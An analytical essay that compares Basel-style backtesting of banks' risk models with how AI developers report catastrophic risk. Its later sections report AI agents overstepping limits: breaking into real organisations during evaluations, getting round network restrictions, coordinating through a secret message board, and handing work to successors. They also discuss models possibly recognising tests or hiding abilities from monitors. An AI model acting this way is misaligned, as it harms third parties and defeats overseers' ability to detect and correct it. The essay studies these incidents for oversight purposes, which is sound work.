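*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares PDs that were used to set capital requirements with PDs that weren't. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 adopted the IRB approach, and they accounted for about half the loans. Supervisors approved these banks' models one portfolio at a time, typically over five years. Before supervisors approved the model for a portfolio, the bank still estimated PDs for the borrowers in it, but the estimates didn't affect the bank's capital requirements.

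Suppose a firm borrows from two of these banks, but only one has approval to use its own estimates to set capital for the portfolio that contains the firm's loan. Both banks estimate the firm's probability of default (PD) within a year, so their estimates should be similar. Behn and colleagues found that the PD was 22% to 29% lower when the bank used it to set capital, which lowered its capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

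The reported PDs on approved loans were also lower than the default rates that followed. With actual default rates in the formula, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The same banks' PDs for loans awaiting approval didn't show this bias, so an unexpectedly bad economy can't easily explain it.

Several results suggest that the banks' incentives contributed to the understatement. It was larger at banks with little capital to spare, and in the advanced version of the approach, which leaves more to the bank's judgement. It was smaller among the few firms with an outside credit rating, where a supervisor could compare the bank's figure with the rating. Banks also charged higher interest on loans in the approved portfolios, which suggests that their lending staff knew about risks that the PDs left out. Supervisors generally approved the portfolios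 with the best data and models first, which should have made the PDs in those portfolios more accurate.

When an existing borrower's loan moved to the new approach, its PD didn't change significantly, so the study doesn't show that staff lowered figures they knew to be right. But PDs on loans made in the year after the reform understated 2009 default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than PDs on loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in it. For example, a loan officer who hears that a firm's main customer is leaving has less reason to record it if the bank would then need more capital.

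### US banks that rated the same loans

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) with each other instead of with later defaults. They used US supervisors' records of the PDs that 15 banks reported for 14,870 syndicated loans (loans that several banks make together to one borrower) from 2010 to 2013. For each loan and quarter, they calculated how far each bank's PD was from the median of the reporting banks.

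Some banks' estimates were consistently high and others' consistently low, with average differences from the median ranging from 25% below to 69% above. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default (PDs), by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point less in their Tier 1 ratio (core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets). When Plosser and Santos weighted loans by size, the PD gap between low-capital and high-capital banks was as large as one percentage point, which could change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by 33%.

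To test whether banks with little capital were just more optimistic, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and found that its PDs still moved with its capital. The relationship was stronger for large loans, where a low PD reduces required capital more, and for private companies, about which supervisors have less public information. PDs also explained less of the variation in loan interest rates at banks with little capital. If these banks were merely optimistic, we would expect their PDs to fit their interest rates as well as other banks' did.

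Only 2.4 banks on average reported a PD for each loan, so the median was often the midpoint between two banks, and the comparison couldn't show which was wrong. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet determine their capital. They had reason to develop models that would give low figures later, but less to gain from low figures immediately. Unlike the market-risk rules, the credit rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly.

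An earlier Federal Reserve study by Firestone and Rezende found less consistent bias in banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD). The nine banks it covered differed substantially on the same loans, but only a few were regularly above or below the median bank. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links such differences to private information as well as to models and incentives, and finds that loans on which banks disagree more carry higher interest rates. A supervisor who treated every low estimate as false would therefore penalise some banks for having more information.

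### Comparing firms' estimates of the same risk

A supervisor can compare banks' estimates without waiting for borrowers to default. If one bank gives a borrower a 1% probability of default and another gives the same borrower 2%, at least one of them is wrong, and the supervisor can ask both to explain on the day they report. One such gap may be an honest error, but if a bank's estimates are lower than other banks' for hundreds of borrowers, the supervisor has good reason to examine its model.

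Comparing banks' estimates works only if the banks estimate the same thing. Probability of default (PD) is suitable because it describes the borrower, and the Basel definition is meant to give the same answer whichever bank makes the loan. The share of a defaulted loan that a bank recovers is less suitable because it depends partly on the bank's skill. Operational risk is less suitable still, because two banks with different fraud figures may have different amounts of fraud. Supervisors can avoid this problem by giving every bank the same hypothetical portfolio, as the Basel Committee did for market risk in 1994.

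Comparison can't reveal an error that all the firms share. If every bank halves its PDs, each will still be close to the median. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks that know about the comparison may report what they expect the others to report. The estimates would then converge and look more reliable while containing less information. A supervisor could make copying harder by collecting estimates before any bank sees the others'. It would also help to include some estimates from people who gain nothing from a low figure. In Germany, the unapproved portfolios happened to provide estimates of this kind.

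### The output floor and the leverage ratio

The 2017 reforms kept credit models but restricted them. BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* reports limits on the most advanced version for "low-default portfolios", such as loans to large companies. If 500 such companies each have a 0.05% chance of defaulting in a given year, a bank should expect one default every four years. If defaults are independent, the chance of seeing none in a given year is 78%, and it is still 61% if the true default probabilities are twice as high.

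The Committee also set limits that apply even if a supervisor never finds out a model is wrong. According to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017), many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the height of the financial crisis, and a main aim of the reforms was to reduce excessive variation in risk-weighted assets.

The output floor prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the total calculated under the standardised approaches. Suppose the standardised total is $100 billion. A bank whose models give $80 billion uses $80 billion, but a bank whose models give $60 billion must use $72.5 billion. At the basic 8% minimum, the second bank needs $5.8 billion of capital, and lower model estimates would not reduce that amount. Banks must also publish their standardised totals, so investors can see how much each bank's models reduce its requirement.

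The floor limits understatement without detecting it. A bank whose accurate total is $90 billion can still report $72.5 billion and hold $1.4 billion less capital. A bank whose accurate total is $60 billion must hold capital against $72.5 billion, which is more than its risks justify.

The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, mainly its assets, without using risk estimates, so a government bond counts the same as a loan to a struggling company. Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of exposures and a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, so it needs at least $30 billion of capital. If its risk-weighted assets are $400 billion, the 8% requirement is higher, at $32 billion, and sets the bank's minimum. If its models cut risk-weighted assets to $300 billion, the 8% requirement falls by $8 billion to $24 billion, but the leverage ratio still requires $30 billion, so the bank's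 minimum falls by only $2 billion. The reforms also added a leverage buffer for the largest international banks.

### The case for keeping models

Simple rules can encourage banks to take more risk. Under the first Basel accord, a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a sound company as for a loan to a weak one that paid more interest. Critics complained that this made the weak company the more attractive borrower. A binding leverage ratio or output floor can have the same effect, because a bank that sells its safest assets may not be able to reduce its capital.

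GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, an opinion article on the Committee's 2016 proposals for credit models, argues that it is healthy for banks to disagree about risk. If each bank makes its own estimate, banks will lend to different borrowers and be less likely to get into trouble together. If they all use one formula that understates the risk of some asset, they all have a reason to buy it. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low risk weights similarly drew banks into mortgage-backed securities before the crisis. The article also argues that the leverage ratio was already an adequate backstop, and that banks won't maintain expensive models if a high floor removes most of the benefit. *FRTB internal models in fight for survival* reports that the 72.5% floor did make large banks consider giving up their models.

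The argument about herding is serious, but banks' own models don't guarantee different views, because banks can rely on the same data and methods. Some of the variation in the US data also followed banks' need for capital rather than honest disagreement about borrowers. In Germany, loans under approved models required less capital than loans still under the standard approach but tended to have higher losses, so the models were less sensitive to risk than they appeared. They may still have ranked borrowers usefully while understating every borrower's probability of default. A full ban on models discards that ranking, but a floor keeps some of it, because models still affect capital above the floor.

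### The US proposal of March 2026

US regulators have proposed a full ban on using banks' own models to set capital requirements for credit and operational risk. The largest US banks now calculate their requirements with both standardised rules and their own models, and must meet the higher of the two. This works like an output floor of 100%, so a bank can't use its models to get below the standardised requirement. Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026) notes that the standardised requirement is already the higher one for most of the very largest banks. The proposal would replace both calculations with a single standardised one.

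Holland & Knight, another law firm, explains that the new operational-risk charge would depend on income, expenses and interest-earning assets in a bank's financial statements. A bank could hardly lower the charge by using an optimistic scenario, but reducing fraud wouldn't lower it either. Together with related changes to other rules, the proposals would lower the highest-quality capital that large banks need by about 4.8%, or $42 billion, so removing the models wouldn't necessarily raise capital requirements.

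The plan was still a proposal in June 2026, and the agencies accepted comments on it until 18 June. It would keep internal models for market risk, where Jones Day says "high-frequency data permit robust calibration".

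## What AI developers report about their own risk

Developers of frontier AI (the most capable systems) publish assessments of the catastrophic risks their systems pose, but mostly in words rather than numbers. To score these assessments the way bank supervisors score VaR, a regulator would need to know which later events count as exceedances and how many the developer expected.

Most of what AI developers report about their own risk appears in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies the release of a model and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report covers all of a company's models. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, now publishes both. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the current version of the company's safety policy.

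### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer thinks that a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy, sets thresholds for models that could do any of the following:

- help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19
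- carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress

In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the first threshold and judged that it had not crossed the second or the fourth. It considered the third relevant to the model and rated that risk separately.

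Anthropic based its judgement about new weapons on more than test scores. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the stronger model. Anthropic still placed Opus 5 lower, partly because of a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 and the other delivered none. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, objected that no competent user would let the model sit idle for eight hours, as it did in one run. The objection seems fair, because the threshold concerns what a well-funded team could achieve with the model's help.

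A claim that a model has not crossed a threshold can later be proved false. If an outside laboratory showed that a team could use Opus 5 in place of a leading weapons expert, that would contradict the card. But Anthropic doesn't state how likely its claim is to be wrong. If a developer makes ten such claims without giving probabilities and one proves false, a regulator can't tell whether that is more errors than the developer expected.

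Some threshold statements are precautionary, and no later event can contradict them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company classified Astra at that level on 1 September under its own Preparedness Framework. The August statement would still have been true if Astra had later proved harmless. A regulator has less reason to worry about such statements because they burden the developer, as a high VaR burdens a bank by raising the capital it must hold.

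The developer also defines its own risk thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons to models that can substitute for scarce experts. He expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. A bank can't do this with exceedances because its regulator defines them.

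### Ratings in words

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it acts for reasons that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The rating covers only the risk that such behaviour contributes to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) contains the first rating, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) and the Opus 5 card contain later ones.

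| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| 14 August 2026 | All models as of 15 July | Low |

Sonnet 5 was riskier than its predecessors, and Anthropic judged Opus 5 riskier than every model released before Mythos Preview, an earlier and more powerful system. The risk rating stayed at "very low" both times. Because the range of risk that "very low" covers is unknown, a reader can't tell whether the risk grew by 10% or became ten times as large.

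The rating also gives no expected number of events. One reader may take "very low" to mean a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe in a year, and another one in a million. Both would expect a year without a catastrophe, so such a year doesn't show which reading is right. If a catastrophe did happen, a developer that had reported one in a million would almost certainly have been wrong, but one that had reported "very low" could still say the event had been unlikely.

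Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change its risk assessment. This is closer to what a regulator needs, because a developer that names such observations in advance can't easily explain them away afterwards. For scoring, the regulator would also need to know how often the developer expected to see them.

Outside reviewers can examine the argument for a risk rating even if no event can test the rating itself. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has done this twice for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low, although it thought several supporting claims were weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported a second "very low" rating, for the risk from automated research.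 These reviews resemble a supervisor's review of a bank's model before the bank has any results to compare with it.

Such reviews are not yet routine. A trust that helps govern Anthropic may request an outside review of each risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't request one for the August report. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research group GovAI welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but adds that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

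### A formula without numbers

In the August report, Anthropic came close to a numerical estimate. As Mowshowitz describes it, the report defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. It then divides misalignment into a known kind, an unknown kind that would affect a model's behaviour broadly, and an unknown kind that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each kind,

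risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total risk is the sum over all three. A bank's risk department would recognise this kind of calculation, but Anthropic uses words instead of numbers. For instance, it rates unknown broad misalignment "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm from it.

Words like "low" and "likely" can't be multiplied with any precision. If a "low" probability means 1% to 10%, and "likely" prevention leaves 5% to 30% of the harm, then the probability multiplied by the remaining share of harm is between 0.05% and 3%, a sixtyfold range. That range doesn't include uncertainty about the size of the harm.

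Anthropic's separate claims implied that overall risk was "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. According to Axios, the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It also wrote that it was less confident about its newest internal model, because Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. Raising the rating was reasonable, but the formula didn't require it. The Basel rules, by contrast, specify how a fifth exceedance changes a bank's multiplier.

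Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. If that is true, the lack of evidence of dangerous behaviour is reassuring. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably right for now, but notes that much of the evidence comes from tests, and a model that was good at hiding might also recognise a test. This is one of the few claims in the report that an obvious event would contradict, in this case the discovery that a model had acted covertly for some time. But that discovery is less likely if the claim is false, because the model would be better at hiding.

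### The numbers that developers do publish

Most of the numbers in the Opus 5 card are test scores. For example, Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. An outside laboratory can repeat such a test, just as a supervisor can give several banks the same hypothetical portfolio. The score measures what the model knows, but it doesn't estimate how often people will be harmed.

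One figure in the card measures how often the model misbehaved in real use. Anthropic monitored Opus 5's responses for misconduct while staff used the model internally. In fewer than 0.01% of responses, the model tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to use a service illegitimately. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases and had no independent goal.

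This figure describes the past, but Anthropic could easily turn it into a forecast. If it predicted a rate of at most 0.01% for the next quarter, a regulator could check whether the count exceeded 100 attempts per million responses.

Two problems from banking would recur. First, the developer decides which responses to monitor and what counts as an attempt, much as banks once decided whether to include fees in their trading results. A company that improved its monitoring would find more attempts and look worse. Second, a frequency does not measure severity. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and that in three of those cases they broke into real systems. Three in 141,006 is about 0.002%, well below the rate in the card, although a single evaluation run may contain many responses.

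### What the incidents of 2026 could test

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also investigated, and they and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

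On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic found the breaches when it reviewed past evaluations after the events at OpenAI. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

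None of these events counts as an exceedance of anything the two companies had stated. Anthropic's ratings concern catastrophes, and the break-ins were not catastrophes. A threshold describes what a model can do, so a successful attack may confirm that a model is capable but can't show that it attacked more often than its developer expected. The 0.01% figure covers only the monitored use of Opus 5, which was not one of the models Anthropic named.

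A numerical forecast of break-ins would have been easier to test than "very low", which is compatible with an average of one a year or one a month. If Anthropic had predicted in April an average of one a year during its evaluations, the chance of three or more in the four months to the end of July would have been about 0.5%, assuming break-ins are independent, and the forecast would have looked badly wrong. If it had predicted one a month, the chance would have been about 76%, and three would have been unremarkable.

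The incidents do bear on some of the reasoning behind the ratings. METR had agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6 partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence about frequent incidents, but it hardly tests a claim about catastrophe. The later break-ins also show that a clean record may only mean that nobody has looked. Anthropic's evaluations dated back to April, but the company didn't disclose the break-ins until the end of July, whereas a bank's trading loss appears in its accounts the same day.

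In its August report, Anthropic argued that a model attempting something catastrophic would have to plan it at length and would probably be caught at least once. Mowshowitz answers that the company had failed to notice its own models breaking into real organisations. The break-ins make it harder to believe that Anthropic's monitoring would notice a catastrophic attempt in time, though they don't refute the argument, which concerns deliberate attempts at far greater harm.

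The Hugging Face attack also shows that any count of harmful events would depend on how they are defined. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to find out how their evaluation was scored. Anthropic's misalignment threat model covers intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes, while Mowshowitz regards most of what happened at OpenAI as incidental harm. A regulator counting such events would have to decide beforehand whether to include an attack like this. It would also have to decide whether 700 agents acting together are one event or 700, which is a harder version of the problem that clustered exceedances pose for banks.

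### What the reporting laws require

Three sets of rules cover AI developers' risk reports: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53); New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that all three cover the use of models inside the company, often weeks or months before any public release. Developers must plan how to manage the risk from this internal use and report on their safeguards and any remaining risk.

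A developer can describe the remaining risk without giving a probability, and neither state law requires a figure. California's act defines the risk as a "foreseeable and material" one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition gives a regulator the size of the loss but not how often to expect it, and calculating VaR requires both.

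The EU code comes closest to requiring a probability. Developers that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but the estimate can be a score or words, so "very low" is probably acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for checking their own risk management and report the results to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues note that the code doesn't itself impose obligations on an outside assurance provider (*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, 2025).

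Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common reporting format for the three regimes. Developers would submit a new report whenever they start to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They would report a set of risk indicators, some of them confidentially to regulators. A common format would let regulators compare companies, even if the companies still described the overall risk in words.

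### The case for numerical estimates

Some researchers want developers to publish probabilities. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five developers' safety frameworks, dating from late 2023 to early 2025, and found that none provided for assigning probabilities. Anthropic has since replaced its framework. The new one calls for developers to give a "strong argument" that a danger is under control, but that argument still need not include a number.

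Collman and two colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a developer to estimate the chance that it has failed to foresee a dangerous ability, the chance that it has failed to detect one, and the chance that it can't provide adequate safeguards. It should then estimate the total remaining risk, including risk from dangers nobody has thought of. They argue that a developer may leave a danger out of its commitments if it can show that the chance of catastrophe is below a stated percentage, but not because it doesn't understand the danger. Their example is Anthropic, which had left out highly persuasive models because it didn't understand the danger well enough.

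One objection is that nobody knows enough to produce such numbers. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and gives this as a reason to rely on arguments. Mowshowitz accepts the formula in the August report as true by definition but doesn't know how anyone would add up the harms. Readers might also mistake a guess of 0.3% for a measurement.

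Collman and colleagues answer that exposing bad estimates is largely the purpose. If a developer understands a danger poorly, its estimate should have a wide range, and the public should see how wide. They point out that NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk at which it would stop. The comparison is limited because NASA can test many components repeatedly before a flight. Collman and colleagues also expect honest figures to be alarming, since they believe building an AI far more capable than people would most likely end in disaster. A developer that disagrees could use the same figures to explain why.

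On balance, the case for publishing numbers seems stronger, because readers can check whether numbers are consistent with each other and compare them from year to year. Anthropic's August report lists eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe. If the company gave each a 0.1% chance per year, it would have to accept a total of up to 0.8%, plus something for routes missing from the list. If the total rose to 4% the next year, readers would see the increase, whereas a description of "very low" might not change. Nobody could soon check these probabilities against events, though, just as decades of results can't test banks' 99.9% estimates for operational risk.

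Some people have compared AI laboratories to bank trading desks before the 2008 crisis. They would require developers to hold capital in proportion to the danger of their models, which would make safer models cheaper to run. This proposal adopts Basel's capital requirement but not its backtest, and someone would still have to measure the danger. Capital absorbs financial losses but could do little about a catastrophe that killed many people. A developer's forecasts of smaller failures, such as break-ins during evaluations, would be easier to score.

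## Which parts of the test carry over to rare AI catastrophes

A regulator that scored AI developers' risk reports the way supervisors score banks' VaR would be relying on six claims:

- A developer's report implies an outcome that someone can count.
- Such outcomes happen often enough to test the report.
- Someone other than the developer can observe them.
- The AI system stays similar while the evidence accumulates.
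- The penalty for a bad record costs the developer more than it gains by understating its risk, and it arrives before the harm.
- The outcomes in the count rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe.

A bank's trading book meets most of these conditions, although the Basel penalty is too small and the count ignores the size of the worst losses. AI catastrophes meet hardly any of them, but precursor events meet more. These are smaller, more frequent failures, such as an agent breaking into a computer system without permission, that probably share causes with a catastrophe.

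### Whether a risk report implies a countable outcome

The EU's Code of Practice allows developers to rate their risk in words such as "very low", which a regulator cannot score. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the Code also allows a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. A regulator could score these ranges, so it would have to require developers to provide them.

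One objection is that developers can't give a probability because nobody can list all the possible catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many AI risks are unanticipated as well as unobserved, so analysts can't list all the events that need probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that experts disagree about both how the scenarios would unfold and what numbers to put in them.

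But a regulator can define a catastrophe by its harm, as California's law does, without saying how it would come about. A bank's VaR doesn't specify why prices will fall either. The objection is therefore about accuracy rather than definition, because a developer's estimate would be partly a guess.

Precursor events are harder to define than they seem. Anthropic's models broke into real companies during evaluations whose instructions said that there was no internet access but didn't say which systems the models could attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it had relied too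 heavily on what the models said they believed, and that their behaviour did show misalignment.

If a regulator had counted only misaligned actions, the count for these incidents could have gone from zero to six runs even though nothing new had happened. The regulator would do better to count observable events, such as an agent gaining access to a system without the owner's consent, and assess the agent's reasons later.

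### How little a clean record shows

Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year and the true chance is 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.9999¹⁰, or 0.999, at the developer's figure and 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, at the true one. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely would give the developer's figure a probability of 52.5% after ten such years.

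Rejecting the 1-in-100 figure at the usual 5% level would take 299 years without a catastrophe. Pooling developers helps only a little. If five developers all understated their risk a hundredfold in this way, they would still have a 60% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, even if their risks were independent. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, since it is about 96 times as likely within ten years at the higher risk, but waiting for one is not an acceptable way to test a report.

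Engineers use subset simulation to estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to happen. *SCARCE* (2026) explains that the method breaks a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones, each conditional on the step before. For example, a failure with a 1 in 10,000 chance might require four steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous step has happened. With 1,000 independent trials of each step, an analyst would see each step happen about 100 times and could estimate the overall probability to within roughly 20%. If the analyst instead ran 4,000 trials of the whole sequence, the failure would probably not happen.

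The hard part is choosing the steps. *SCARCE* calls the need for experts to design them the bottleneck of the classical method and proposes learning them from data. It applies this approach to violations of a chatbot's safety rules, which researchers can provoke safely as often as they like. Nobody should run the last steps of a catastrophe, such as an agent taking over a power grid, outside a simulation. The method therefore extends what a regulator can test, but not as far as the catastrophe itself.

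### A traffic-light test for precursor events

Suppose a developer claims that its agents take an unauthorised action in at most 1 of every 10,000 runs, and a regulator observes 50,000 runs. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the regulator should expect five such actions. With events this rare, the count closely follows the Poisson distribution, under which the chance of exactly x events when m are expected is

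e⁻ᵐ × mˣ / x!

The Basel Committee starts the yellow zone at the lowest count where the probability of that many events or fewer reaches 95%, and the red zone where it reaches 99.99%. The probability is 93.2% for eight or fewer events and 96.8% for nine or fewer, so yellow begins at nine events, and red begins at fifteen.

| True rate per 10,000 runs | Average events in 50,000 runs | Green (0 to 8) | Yellow (9 to 14) | Red (15 or more) |
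|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 93.2% | 6.8% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 10 | 33.3% | 58.4% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 15 | 3.7% | 42.8% | 53.4% |

A developer whose true rate is double the rate it claims stays in the green zone a third of the time. That is somewhat better than the banks' test, in which a bank with twice the proper rate of exceedances stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time.

AI developers could also supply far more data than banks, so precursor events would be frequent enough to test. In a test of 500,000 runs with 50 expected events, the yellow zone would begin at 62 events, and a developer whose true rate was double its claimed rate would land in the green zone less than once in a thousand tests. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs in five months. Even ten million would be more than 60,000 a day,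 so OpenAI could complete the smaller test in a day.

#### Many failures from one cause

The calculation assumes that each run fails independently, but AI agents are often copies of one model facing the same task. Suppose each fault causes five unauthorised actions, one in each of five runs. A developer whose true rate matches its claim should still expect five actions, but from one fault on average. It would have an 18% chance of exactly two faults, which would put it in the yellow zone, and an 8% chance of three or more, which would put it in the red zone. If the runs were independent, its chance of reaching the red zone would be 0.02%.

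The regulator could count faults instead of actions. With only one fault expected, the yellow zone would begin at three faults and the red zone at six. But a developer whose true fault rate was double its claimed rate would stay in the green zone 68% of the time, so most of the benefit of having so many runs would be lost.

Agents may also cause each other to fail. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant the agents in its July cyber test to work independently. Instead, one agent set up a secret message board and, as its computing budget ran down, passed its work to a successor, which assigned jobs to others. The Basel Committee treated ten exceptions with one shared cause as a possible reason for leniency. Such leniency makes little sense for the 700 agents that joined the attack, because an organised group can do more damage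 than the same number of agents acting alone. A regulator should record both the number of separate causes and the size of the largest group.

#### The choice of runs

A developer can lower its incident rate by adding runs in which nothing could go wrong. Anthropic's first review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or 0.43 per 10,000. If the company had claimed a rate of 1 per 10,000, it would have expected about 14 such runs and been well within the green zone, even though three organisations had been broken into. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and knew of seven such runs in total. Dividing those seven by all the transcripts gives a rate about 2,900 times lower than the first.

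Counting runs in which an AI agent had little opportunity to cause harm can distort the test, just as including fees can distort a bank's trading results. The regulator therefore has to specify which runs count, for instance only those in which an agent had tools, a difficult goal and some route to the internet.

#### Behaviour in tests

Runs from real use are better evidence than staged tests, because a model may notice that it is being tested. Collman and colleagues warn that a capable model could hide its abilities from evaluators, in which case the test would understate the risk.

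Evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. When the company recreated the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did similar things about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. A model might behave better outside such a test, or it might persuade itself that the real world is a simulation, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. A regulator can't correct the test results without knowing whether they overstate or understate harmful behavior in the real world.

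### Whether anyone else can see the failures

Unlike a bank's trading losses, most unauthorised actions by AI agents leave traces only in the developer's own logs. The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search missed some relevant transcripts, including evidence of a break-in from January 2026 that it found only in August, while gathering material for METR.

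Suppose a developer's true rate of unauthorised actions is double the rate it claims, but it detects only half of them. It will report five on average, as an accurate developer with perfect monitoring would, and stay in the green zone 93.2% of the time. It could also improve its result by monitoring less. Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring after release as largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised.

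A regulator could reduce this problem by estimating the share of unauthorised actions that the developer misses. If outside reviewers search a random sample of runs and find 20 unauthorised actions, of which the developer had logged 12, the developer probably detects about 60%. Six logged actions would then suggest that about ten occurred. OpenAI has reported a rough check of this kind, in which its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately.

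This works only if the two searches don't tend to miss the same cases. Employees may report the same conspicuous cases that a monitor finds easily. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. An outside reviewer using a similar monitor would probably have missed it too.

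Outsiders also need access, and developers have controlled it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, although a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader, because it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Greg Casar, a US congressman, had asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, which is the number a regulator would need for the count. Casar (2026) complained in September that the company's reply didn't address the question.

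Some evidence suggests that outside observation can work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the 19 actions in its own tests, although the conditions were unlike normal use.

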